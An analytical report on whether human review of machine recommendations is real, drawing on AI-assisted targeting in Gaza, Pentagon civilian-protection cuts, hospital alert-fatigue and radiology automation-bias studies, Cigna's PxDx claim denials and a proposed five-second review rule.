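Aviv Kochavi, who headed the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the 2021 war, he said, "this machine" produced 100 a day. Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* quotes him as adding that the military attacked half of them.

Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase, but the "machine" was a division that included hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as software. Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser, made a smaller claim in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). He said 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, whereas the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times as fast. Extra staff could account for much of the gap between this and the 730-fold figure.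 If Kochavi's division had 300 people, as the target centre did early in the 2023 war, and replaced a group of 20, output per person rose about 50-fold.

The Gospel's output in the 2023 war is harder to establish. The Washington Post reported that the system had helped the military bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November, while Just Security attributed the same number to the whole "target factory" over 27 days. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. The daily averages are similar, at 444 and 429, so the 12,000 was probably the total number of targets attacked by then, including many from files that analysts had compiled before the war.

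Whatever its exact output, the software removed a shortage of targets that had limited earlier bombing. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 the officer in charge of the target bank said the military could, for the first time, produce targets faster than it attacked them. When recommendations are that plentiful, the person checking them becomes the slowest part of the process. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Unit 8200, had written in a book that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in wartime. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence-policy site, warns that armed forces increasingly see human judgement as a bottleneck to remove rather than a safeguard.

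### Was there a quota?

A formal quota sets how many targets a unit must deliver in a given time. No such quota from the Gaza war appears to be public. Truthout describes Lavender as a means of reaching "certain thresholds of killing" every day, but the officers it quotes describe shouting and give no required number. Kochavi's 100 a day was his division's output, not a requirement. The officer who spoke of being judged by output was describing the view among the staff. The evidence therefore supports informal pressure but does not prove a formal quota.

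The permissions, by contrast, were formal. One officer told +972 Magazine that when the general directive became "Collateral Damage 5", staff could strike any target if the strike was expected to kill five or fewer civilians. The directive did not require them to. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that officers did not always approve a house marked at that level. The army had also approved the use of Lavender's lists and reduced the corroboration it required. An officer could usually cite a rule to justify approving a doubtful target, but had only their own judgement to justify refusing one when a superior was asking for more.

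Lowering the threshold can let many more errors through even if reviewers catch the same share of them. Suppose 1,000 people score above the usual threshold and 10 percent of them are wrongly listed. A lower threshold adds another 1,000, of whom 30 percent are wrongly listed. If reviewers catch half of all errors in both cases, the number of people wrongly approved as targets quadruples from 50 to 200, while total approvals nearly double.

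### What a reviewer gains by signing

A superior can count approved targets at the end of every shift, but wrong approvals come to light much later, if at all, and by then it may be impossible to say who should have caught them. In RUSI's 2024 commentary, Sylvia saw no indication that the Israeli military was trying to learn from its strikes, and he cited +972's claim that the military had stopped assessing damage after strikes on junior militants. Without these assessments, a reviewer may never learn that a man they approved as a target was a civilian.

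Correct rejections can also go unrecorded. According to a 2021 report cited by Just Security, the Israeli military had not kept records of targets that analysts examined and rejected. The report's concern was training the software, which had no examples of non-targets to learn from. But the missing records also meant that an analyst who spent a day correctly ruling out a building had no evidence of that work. The think tank behind the report told Brumfiel that it hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

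A reviewer does not always lose out by rejecting a target, however. One of the Lavender officers said that staff did not care if an attack fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. With a list that long, pressure for output mainly shortens the checks. Suppose a reviewer must deliver 60 approved targets in a ten-hour shift, a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, and a full check takes 30 minutes. The reviewer can complete only 20 full checks, which yield 18 approvals. To reach 60, they must cut the average check to about nine minutes, even if they still reject every wrong target they recognise. When the list runs short, each rejection also reduces the day's total, which gives the reviewer a reason to avoid rejecting anything.

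### How a shortcut becomes the standard

Researchers who study industrial accidents call this production pressure. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as working within three boundaries: economic failure, an unbearable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push the work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both tendencies move the work towards unsafe performance, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary lies until there is an accident. In a targeting cell, the equivalent of economic failure is running out of targets.

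Rasmussen also saw that layers of protection can hide the drift. A person who neglects one layer sees no harm as long as the others work. An analyst may skip checking a source because staff in the target room will look at the file, while they assume that the analyst checked it. Both shortcuts save time, and each seems safe on its own.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to accept such shortcuts. She examined why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttles had returned safely, so the engineers analysed the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. That judgement became the standard for the next flight, and later they accepted worse damage. Vaughan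 called this the normalisation of deviance and stressed that the people involved believed they were following the rules.

In a targeting cell, a similar process would begin on a busy day, when an officer approves names based on one source instead of the usual two. Nobody complains. The cell delivers more targets that day, and its commander comes to expect the higher number, which the staff can reach only by relying on one source again. Newcomers then learn the shorter check as normal. NASA recovered its boosters and could inspect the seals, but a cell that receives no damage assessments has less chance of noticing that anything is wrong.

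Gaza only partly fits this pattern. Vaughan described a gradual change over several years, whereas the Israeli army deliberately relaxed its rules in the first weeks of the war. Gradual change can explain only what happened afterwards, when some staff dropped the remaining checks.

### Fewer people to object

The time available for each review depends on staffing as well as volume. In the United States, the largest known cuts fell on staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. The Pentagon's programme for this, begun in 2022, called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks before an attack. Allam reported that the administration ended the programme in 2025 and also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target.

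Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (2026) says that about two dozen staff remain. *Informe* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT, says that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 employees to 9 in 2025. The counts may both be right, because the centre was one part of the wider programme. Each shows a loss of more than three-quarters of the staff.

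Going from 200 people to 24 reduces the time available for each target as much as an eightfold rise in volume would. If 200 people had done nothing but review targets for eight hours a day during the Iran campaign, they could have spent about four hours and 40 minutes on each. Twenty-four people would have had 34 minutes. The real figures would be much lower because these staff had other duties, but the proportion would be the same.

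*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration.

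The number of deaths the cuts caused is uncertain. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official count for 2025, which excludes strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The toll depends on how many strikes there were and where, and a military with fewer people to examine reports of civilian deaths may confirm fewer of them.

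By October 2023, 60 percent of the staff of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, according to one of the Post's sources. The unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI. A reviewer with doubts about a target needs somebody senior who will listen. Junior analysts had once been able to go over their bosses' heads and warn senior commanders directly, but two former military leaders said that the emphasis on technology had eroded that habit.

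### Telling pressure from misplaced trust

Automation bias and pressure for output lead to different predictions about the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject. An army could measure this rate with seeded tests, which insert recommendations known to be wrong into the workflow.

| What changes | Prediction if automation bias is the cause | Prediction if pressure is the cause |
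|---|---|---|
| Reviewers get training, with the same volume and demands | Catch rate rises | Little change |
| Superiors demand more approvals, with the same files and hours | Little change | Catch rate falls |
| The threshold drops because superiors want more targets | Catch rate rises as reviewers meet more errors | Catch rate falls |

To separate the explanations, a test has to keep the files and hours the same and change only the demand placed on reviewers. Giving them more files would not work, because busy people also lean more heavily on a machine. Suppose two groups each review 100 files, ten of them wrong, and a commander tells one group to approve at least 95. That group can reject no more than five files, so it can catch at most half of the wrong ones, however well trained its members are.

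No published experiment appears to have tested this with targeting staff, so the evidence is mostly testimony. Some of it points to automation bias rather than pressure. B. attributed the shrinking checks to growing trust in Lavender, and his workload did not force him to hurry. A soldier told the Post that the troops who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions were poorly trained, which suggests training might have helped. Officers who regret what they did also have a motive to blame their superiors.

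Automation bias cannot explain the changing threshold. An officer who trusted Lavender's scores would have had less reason to attack people with low ones. By B.'s account, the staff attacked them because they had run out of people with high scores and their superiors wanted more. Automation bias also cannot easily explain why the army relaxed its corroboration rule at the start of the war, before reviewers had used the software in that campaign. Pressure and permission from above therefore better explain why the checks shrank in Gaza, although trust in the machine probably made it easier to go along.

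The two causes can also work together. Mimran told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure may think "life will be much easier if we flow with the machine". RUSI's commentary attributed the hurried reviews to a combination of automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue.

Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies in decisions made high in the organisation, not in an operator's bias. The army's sweeping approval for Lavender's lists seems to be a case of this. An analyst who followed it may have known how often the software was wrong, and a course on automation bias would not have restored the check that the army had made optional.

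## What does medicine's experience with ignored alerts show?

Hospitals have published far more than any army about how people respond to a machine's advice. Researchers have counted millions of warnings from prescribing software, and some have reviewed patients' charts to judge whether doctors were right to ignore them. Overworked doctors reject most of these warnings, so the usual complaint in hospitals is the reverse of the one about Gaza.

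### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software compares the order with a drug database and the patient's record. It shows an alert if the dose looks too high, the patient already takes a similar drug, or the new drug could react badly with another drug or trigger a known allergy. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by confirming the order anyway. Some systems require a reason or a password to override the most serious alerts, while others require only a click.

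Computerised prescribing systems can prevent many mistakes. In one American study, serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 86 percent after four and a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the software. But the number of warnings causes trouble. Van der Sijs (2009) recalls in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that doctors complained about useless alerts at the Rotterdam hospital where she led the introduction of computerised prescribing. The doctors admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them.

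Alert fatigue occurs when people receive so many warnings that they dismiss them, including valid ones. Researchers usually infer it from logs of what doctors clicked, but they can't tell from the logs whether a doctor dismissed a warning out of fatigue or had good reason to.

### Most overrides are right, but not for every alert

The most quoted figure in this field comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues, reprinted in her thesis. They found 17 papers on overridden drug alerts, nine of them with numbers, and concluded that doctors override 49 to 96 percent of alerts. But doctors at one British hospital overrode only 27 percent of serious overdose warnings, and a Canadian study reported 35 percent for drug interaction alerts, apparently because its software counted some interactions in another category.

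Few of the overrides led to harm. In three of the studies, patients suffered an adverse event after 2.3, 2.5 and 6 percent of overridden alerts. Two of those studies also measured preventable harm, which followed 0.8 percent of overrides in one and none in the other. In two studies that checked whether the alerts were correct, more than a third were false alarms.

In a later, larger study, researchers examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient prescribing and found that doctors had overridden about half. They reviewed the charts for 600 of the overrides and judged 53 percent appropriate, though the share varied widely by type of alert. Doctors overrode 77 percent of allergy warnings and 78 percent of warnings about patients' kidney function, but the reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 percent of the kidney ones. Out of every 100 alerts of each kind, doctors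 therefore wrongly dismissed about six allergy warnings and 69 kidney warnings.

On hospital wards, too, whether overrides were appropriate depended on the type of alert. Over three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 73 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers considered about 60 percent of all overrides appropriate, but only 2 percent when the alert suggested a substitute drug for a patient with poor kidney function. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) studied more than 150,000 allergy warnings. Clinicians overrode about four in five, and independent reviewers agreed with more than 96 percent of those decisions.

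Prescribers who override many alerts can still be right to do so most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled drug-interaction alerts overridden by the 62 primary-care prescribers with the most overrides, and 68 percent of the sampled overrides were appropriate.

These judgements do seem to track danger to patients. In a study of intensive care, about four in five overrides were appropriate, and the inappropriate ones were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with a potential or definite injury from the drug. Even a small share of inappropriate overrides can harm many patients. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that American clinicians dismissed 57.6 million drug alerts in 2014, about 5.5 million of them inappropriately, and that these inappropriate dismissals led to some 196,600 adverse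 drug events.

A raw override rate, whether from a hospital or an army, therefore means little until somebody has judged whether the overrides were right.

### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested what makes clinicians stop responding to alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. The software had sent these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts.

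The share of reminders that clinicians accepted was about 30 percent lower with each additional reminder they received per visit. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding more would soon reduce the total number accepted. For example, a clinician who sees two reminders per visit and accepts 30 percent of them would accept 60 in every 100 visits. A third reminder per visit would cut acceptance to 21 percent but raise the total slightly, to 63. The total would fall to 59 with four reminders and 51 with five.

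The 30 percent figure does not apply to drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of those, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Ancker and colleagues also found no effect of workload, measured by numbers of patients and visits, but they did find an effect of repetition. When the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points, acceptance was 10 percent lower. The study was observational, and clinicians with complicated patients may have had good reasons to decline more reminders, though the analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were.

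Ancker and colleagues found no steady loss of interest in six newly introduced reminders. Wang and colleagues, however, found signs of habit in doctors' responses to one alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the record of a patient whose urinary catheter had been in place for a long time, and asked whether the patient still needed it. Doctors dismissed 91 percent of 66,049 alerts, most of them in under three seconds. They took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond to their first alert and 2.4 seconds to respond to their sixtieth. Senior specialists dismissed the alert about as quickly as interns did.

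To measure habit, the researchers gave each doctor a score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

New score = old score + learning rate × (action − old score)

The action counts as 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65. A rise of one standard deviation was associated with 64 to 81 percent higher odds of dismissing the next alert. This is consistent with habit, but the score is based only on past behaviour, so a doctor who kept dismissing the alert for a sound reason would also have a high score.

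The 91 percent also looks worse than it was, because doctors could have reviewed every patient's catheter and still clicked away nine alerts in ten. The 1,874 patients set off about 35 alerts each, because the alert kept returning until a doctor dealt with it. Doctors responded properly to 5,813 alerts, or about three per patient.

### Why doctors refuse and targeting staff agree

Overloaded doctors override alerts, while overloaded targeting staff reportedly approve the machine's recommendations. The simplest explanation is that both do what lets them continue their work. An alert arrives after the doctor has chosen a drug, so accepting it means reopening that decision and finding an alternative. A target recommendation is already a plan, so approving it completes the task, while refusing it means explaining why and perhaps finding another target.

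In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one clinician recalled opening a chart with "a very specific goal" and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. The update was not a priority at that moment, so the prompt was in the way.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them clear these drugs slowly. Doctors accepted 96 percent of the warnings when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller, but only 40 percent when the patient had one. Changing an established treatment takes more effort than choosing a different drug at the start, which may partly explain the gap. Doctors may also have reasoned, sensibly, that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

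The effort needed to ignore a warning also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. Doctors could ignore the mildest warnings without taking any extra step, and the hospital stopped only 1 percent of those prescriptions. At the middle level, doctors had to revise the order or write down a reason, and the hospital stopped 54 percent. At the top level, they had to revise the order, and the hospital stopped 97 percent. The levels covered different kinds of mistake, so effort cannot explain the whole difference, but it probably explains much of it.

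The same hospital had a second check that resembles the lapse from consent into veto described earlier. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a middle-level prescription and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist could object. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went ahead. This happened with 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists, more than a fifth. When pharmacists did object, doctors rejected the objection in 60 of 220 cases.

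If this explanation is right, we would expect targeting staff to accept recommendations but ignore warnings that would slow them down. That fits what CNN's sources said about the ignored alerts before the Minab strike. A general trust in machines would not explain why staff ignored them. No published study appears to have given the same staff both recommendations and warnings and compared their responses, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

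### Doctors who follow a wrong machine

Radiologists are a closer parallel to a targeting cell, because AI can suggest what a scan shows before they have formed their own view. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, still calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

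In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows how often the radiologists in the first experiment rated mammograms correctly, and how often readers in the second rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable.

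| Experience | Correct mammogram ratings, AI right | Correct mammogram ratings, AI wrong | "Unremarkable" brain scans, no AI | "Unremarkable" brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Both experiments suggest that experience protects people from wrong AI suggestions, but the amount of protection differed. The most experienced mammogram readers still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI misled them, whereas the most experienced brain-scan readers were not swayed. The brain-scan result is based on only 30 ratings per group. The mammogram figures may exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions because the comparison was with right suggestions, which may have helped readers. The mammogram experiment also used a pretend AI, with an error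 rate of 30 percent in the main test.

People seem to resist wrong advice better when they commit to an answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants interpreted X-ray examinations before seeing the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the drop is many times smaller than in the mammogram experiment, where readers saw the AI's suggestion from the start, as targeting staff usually do.

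Trust can also grow without changing any decision, in which case a log of final decisions would not show it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists were asked why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Those who changed their rating gave varied reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Those who only became more or less confident mostly said they trusted the AI over their first judgement.

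### What happens when hospitals send fewer alerts

One way to reduce fatigue is tiering, or presenting alerts differently according to how serious they are. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one tiered its alerts, and its doctors complied with 29 percent of 31,876 alerts, compared with 10 percent of 39,474 at the other.

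Doctors complied with 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the tiered centre and 34 percent at the other. The tiered centre used hard stops for these alerts, which do not let the doctor proceed, so the 100 percent is little evidence of persuasion. The moderate alerts are a fairer test, and doctors complied with 29 percent of them at the tiered centre and 10 percent at the other. However, the centres may have differed in other ways, and labels alone can reduce compliance. When van der Sijs and her colleagues added the level of seriousness to the text of alerts in Rotterdam, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them.

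Removing the less serious alerts has mixed effects. When one urban medical centre stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity, the share of orders that set off any alert fell from 26 to 16 percent, and acceptance rose from 5.3 to 7.4 percent, a relative improvement of 40 percent. But there were so many fewer alerts that, by a rough calculation, the number accepted fell from about 3,300 to 2,900, which may mean that doctors missed a few hundred useful corrections.

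The strongest evidence that more relevant alerts help comes from a randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched one after another to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave 12 percent fewer of those combinations after the switch, when the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients. Four of the units had no drug-interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from adding relevant alerts rather than removing irrelevant ones.

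*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (2025), another randomised trial, had a similar result for bedside alarms that sound when patients at risk of falling get up. Wards that used the alarms less did no worse on falls than wards that carried on as usual. The trial could not determine whether removing the alarms altogether would be as safe.

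Alerts can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, most of them weak, and found that 58 reported better prescribing. Benefits were less common in the randomised trials (8 of 13) than in the other studies (50 of 56). The review also describes a trial of a near-hard stop against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a common antibiotic. The researchers ended the trial early because some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others came off warfarin by mistake.

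This suggests that targeting software should give only a few warnings, that these should usually be right, and that hard stops should be reserved for the worst cases. The functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab flag inconsistent intelligence. If they also flag thousands of sound targets, officers will probably learn to click past them, as doctors have. A hard stop on any building that nobody had checked for years would have forced someone to look at the school again. It would also have delayed some sound strikes, just as a hard stop in medicine can delay an antibiotic that a patient needs.

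### What hospitals can check and armies often cannot

When a doctor wrongly overrides an alert, the patient is usually unharmed, because they tolerate the drug or a nurse or pharmacist catches the mistake. Nothing comparable limits the harm from a wrong strike, so the rate of harm per mistake that hospitals might accept is no guide to how many errors a targeting cell can accept.

Hospitals can also discover a mistake afterwards, because the patient is still there the next day and blood tests or a longer stay may reveal it. Even so, only 11 of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed reported patient outcomes. After a strike, an army may have no access to the site, or may not assess the damage at all.

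Reviewers in medicine can reread the chart, which includes the diagnosis, the test results and the doctor's reason for overriding the alert. Rereading can expose errors that the alerts missed. The Shanghai software flagged only two to four wrong doses of a children's nasal spray a month until pharmacists noticed a mistake in how it read the dose. The dose in the ordering system was two sprays in each nostril, twice the proper dose for young children, but the checking software counted it as two sprays in total. After the pharmacists corrected the rule, the software flagged 3,022 such prescriptions in a single month. An army could search its target files for the same kind of mistake only if it kept the evidence that the reviewer saw, and outsiders would need access to that evidence.

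A hospital can measure which drug alerts are reliable and keep using the results, because two drugs that interact this year will interact next year and no enemy is trying to mislead the prescribing system. In a war, such results can go out of date as soon as the enemy adapts, and warnings that officers had rightly learned to ignore may then become the important ones.

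## Can review time show whether control is real?

Review time is easier to measure than judgement, because software can record when an officer opens a target file and when they approve it. Short times are much more informative than long ones. If a task takes at least 40 seconds and an officer approves after ten seconds, the officer did not do the whole task. A ten-minute review does not prove that the officer studied every image, because they may have spent the time on the phone.

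### Setting a minimum

The minimum review time has to come from the steps the task requires. For a planned strike on a building, it might look like this, with the figures in seconds invented for illustration.

| Step | Fewest plausible seconds |
|---|---|
| Open the image and find the building | 5 |
| Check the date of the image | 2 |
| Read a 60-word summary of the source that identified the target | 15 |
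| Look for civilians in and around the building | 10 |
| Read the damage estimate | 8 |
| Total | 40 |

The minimum review time should be low, close to what a quick and experienced officer needs when nothing in the file is odd. If an army used the typical time as the minimum, about half of its honest reviews would fall below it. The army could find the minimum by timing skilled staff as they review files and report one detail from every step, then taking the fastest times with accurate reports.

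The minimum review time differs by type of target. A rocket launcher in open desert may need little more than a look at a recent image. The minimum also depends on which steps are the reviewing officer's job. The Israeli officer who described 20-second checks was listening for a man's voice, and 20 seconds is long enough for that. His approvals were nominal because of what he was checking for, and timing the checks would not have revealed this.

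An approval after 30 seconds shows that the officer skipped or rushed at least one of the five steps, but not which ones. After three seconds, the officer has barely had time to find the building, so almost nothing in the file could have changed the officer's decision.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose two officers each review 100 files and average 60 seconds per file. One spends 45 to 80 seconds on each file. The other approves 90 files in ten seconds each and spends eight and a half minutes on each of the remaining ten. The averages don't show that the second officer falls below the 40-second minimum 90 times while the first never does.

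An average can also make careful work look careless. If an officer rejects 50 pictures of empty fields in two seconds each and spends 50 seconds on each of 50 approvals, the average is 26 seconds, even though every approval meets the minimum. An investigator should therefore separate approvals from rejections, look at every review time, and start with the share of approvals below the minimum.

Changes in review time over a shift can show when review begins to fail. If 5 percent of approvals take less than the minimum time in the first hour and 60 percent do in the tenth, the likely reason is tiredness or a growing queue, provided the later files were no easier. Familiarity can also shorten review times, as it probably did for the Singapore doctors, who soon knew what was in the catheter alert.

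Another useful check is to compare review times for clear and doubtful cases. Someone who has not seen the times first has to sort the files, perhaps counting a case as doubtful if the image is old or the sources conflict. Officers who take 50 seconds over clear cases and two minutes over doubtful ones are evidently noticing a difference. If they take 50 and 52 seconds, they are probably not reading the files, or not taking in what they read. The students in the Tomahawk experiment showed the same warning sign when the computer's advice was wrong.

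This comparison needs many files because individual reviews vary a lot. It can also be unfair to reviewers when a deadline cuts every review to the same length.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

The best-documented use of review times to challenge human approval comes from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and another news outlet reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

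Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. Former employees said that if the treatment and diagnosis did not match, a doctor signed the refusal without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". At that speed, doctors were not spending even 1.2 seconds looking at each claim, because they were not looking at individual claims.

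The number of refusals supports the finding even without the 1.2-second figure. An internal spreadsheet recorded 121,000 refusals by one doctor in January and February 2022. If she had spent eight hours a day for 40 days on nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each, hardly enough to open a medical record and find the relevant page.

Cigna (2023) replied in a press release that PxDx was software for matching codes, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and that it sped up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and treatments. Cigna said patients had already received the treatment, so nobody went without care. In a longer statement, Cigna said that the system automatically paid 94 percent of the claims it checked and that doctors reviewed the mismatches. The patient's own doctor could resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code.

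Part of this defence is reasonable. If a decision requires only a comparison of two codes, a person adds little, and experts can exercise their medical judgement when they draw up the list. Cigna said that its list included more than 200 diagnoses that justified a vitamin D test. But a list cannot allow for circumstances that nobody foresaw when it was written. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had found a deficiency, and paid only after an independent reviewer judged it necessary. One successful appeal is weak evidence of how often the refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so most mistakes would never have been discovered.

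In May 2023 ProPublica reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents and that two accreditation bodies had opened investigations. Patients sued in July. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed some of their claims but allowed the challenge to PxDx to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge ruled that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plain meaning of that promise. He also wrote that doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on each request.

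At that stage of a case, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the 1.2-second figure is correct. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the figure but admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary. The two sides were still gathering evidence when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the schedule put the trial at the end of November 2027.

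### When a short approval is legitimate

A commander may properly authorise a strike in 15 seconds if an analyst has spent two hours identifying the target and a lawyer has spent half an hour assessing the expected harm. The commander may then only need to weigh that harm against the value of the target.

An investigator examining this kind of approval should ask whether somebody spent at least the minimum time on each step. The total time is not enough, because three people could spend an hour between them on the damage estimate while nobody checks what the building is. The earlier work must also be recent enough to rely on. Staff had reviewed the school at Minab several times before the strike without correcting its entry.

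In PxDx cases, Cigna's doctors had no earlier reading of the patient's file to rely on. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, told ProPublica that neither a doctor nor a nurse reviewed them. More complicated claims went to a nurse first, and a doctor then decided whether to accept the nurse's recommendation to refuse.

Debby Day, who reviewed such claims for Cigna for more than 16 years, said the nurses' files increasingly contained errors. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes several she caught. One nurse had entered a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, when the injury was to the hip. A doctor who trusted either file could have signed a wrongful refusal within seconds. Earlier review therefore justifies a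 quick signature only if the earlier reviewers are reliable, and the person signing cannot tell that from how long those reviewers took.

### Five seconds before an attack

The best-known attempt to write review time into law is ARI's proposal to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases the number mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. According to ARI, people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving considerably until about seven seconds.

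ARI also cites combat research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made it harder to tell friend from enemy. This is weaker support because it concerns how old the information on a screen was, not how long people had to think about it.

ARI accepts that air defence cannot wait, and would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and missiles. A gun that fires six seconds after detecting a missile would have one second left after a five-second review. Commanders could also waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. In response to the worry that China or Russia would gain an advantage in speed, ARI says that Aegis and Patriot already leave their supervisors time to intervene, "in the low single-digit seconds". Fast weapons can therefore leave people some time, but low single digits presumably means fewer than five seconds, so the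 same systems might break the rule unless they were exempt.

The exemption has a more serious weakness if it depends on how the machine classifies its target. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and the battery's operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that attacks radars. An exemption based on that classification would have removed the delay even though the classification was wrong.

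More time does not help people who misunderstand what the machine is about to do. After the Tornado incident, the US Army kept its Patriot launchers on standby so that a person had to act deliberately before they could fire. According to ARI's account of a second shooting, a tactical director then ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them, but either did not know or had forgotten that the system would then attack automatically, which it did. A five-second delay could have saved the aircraft only if the Patriot crew had realised that the countdown had begun.

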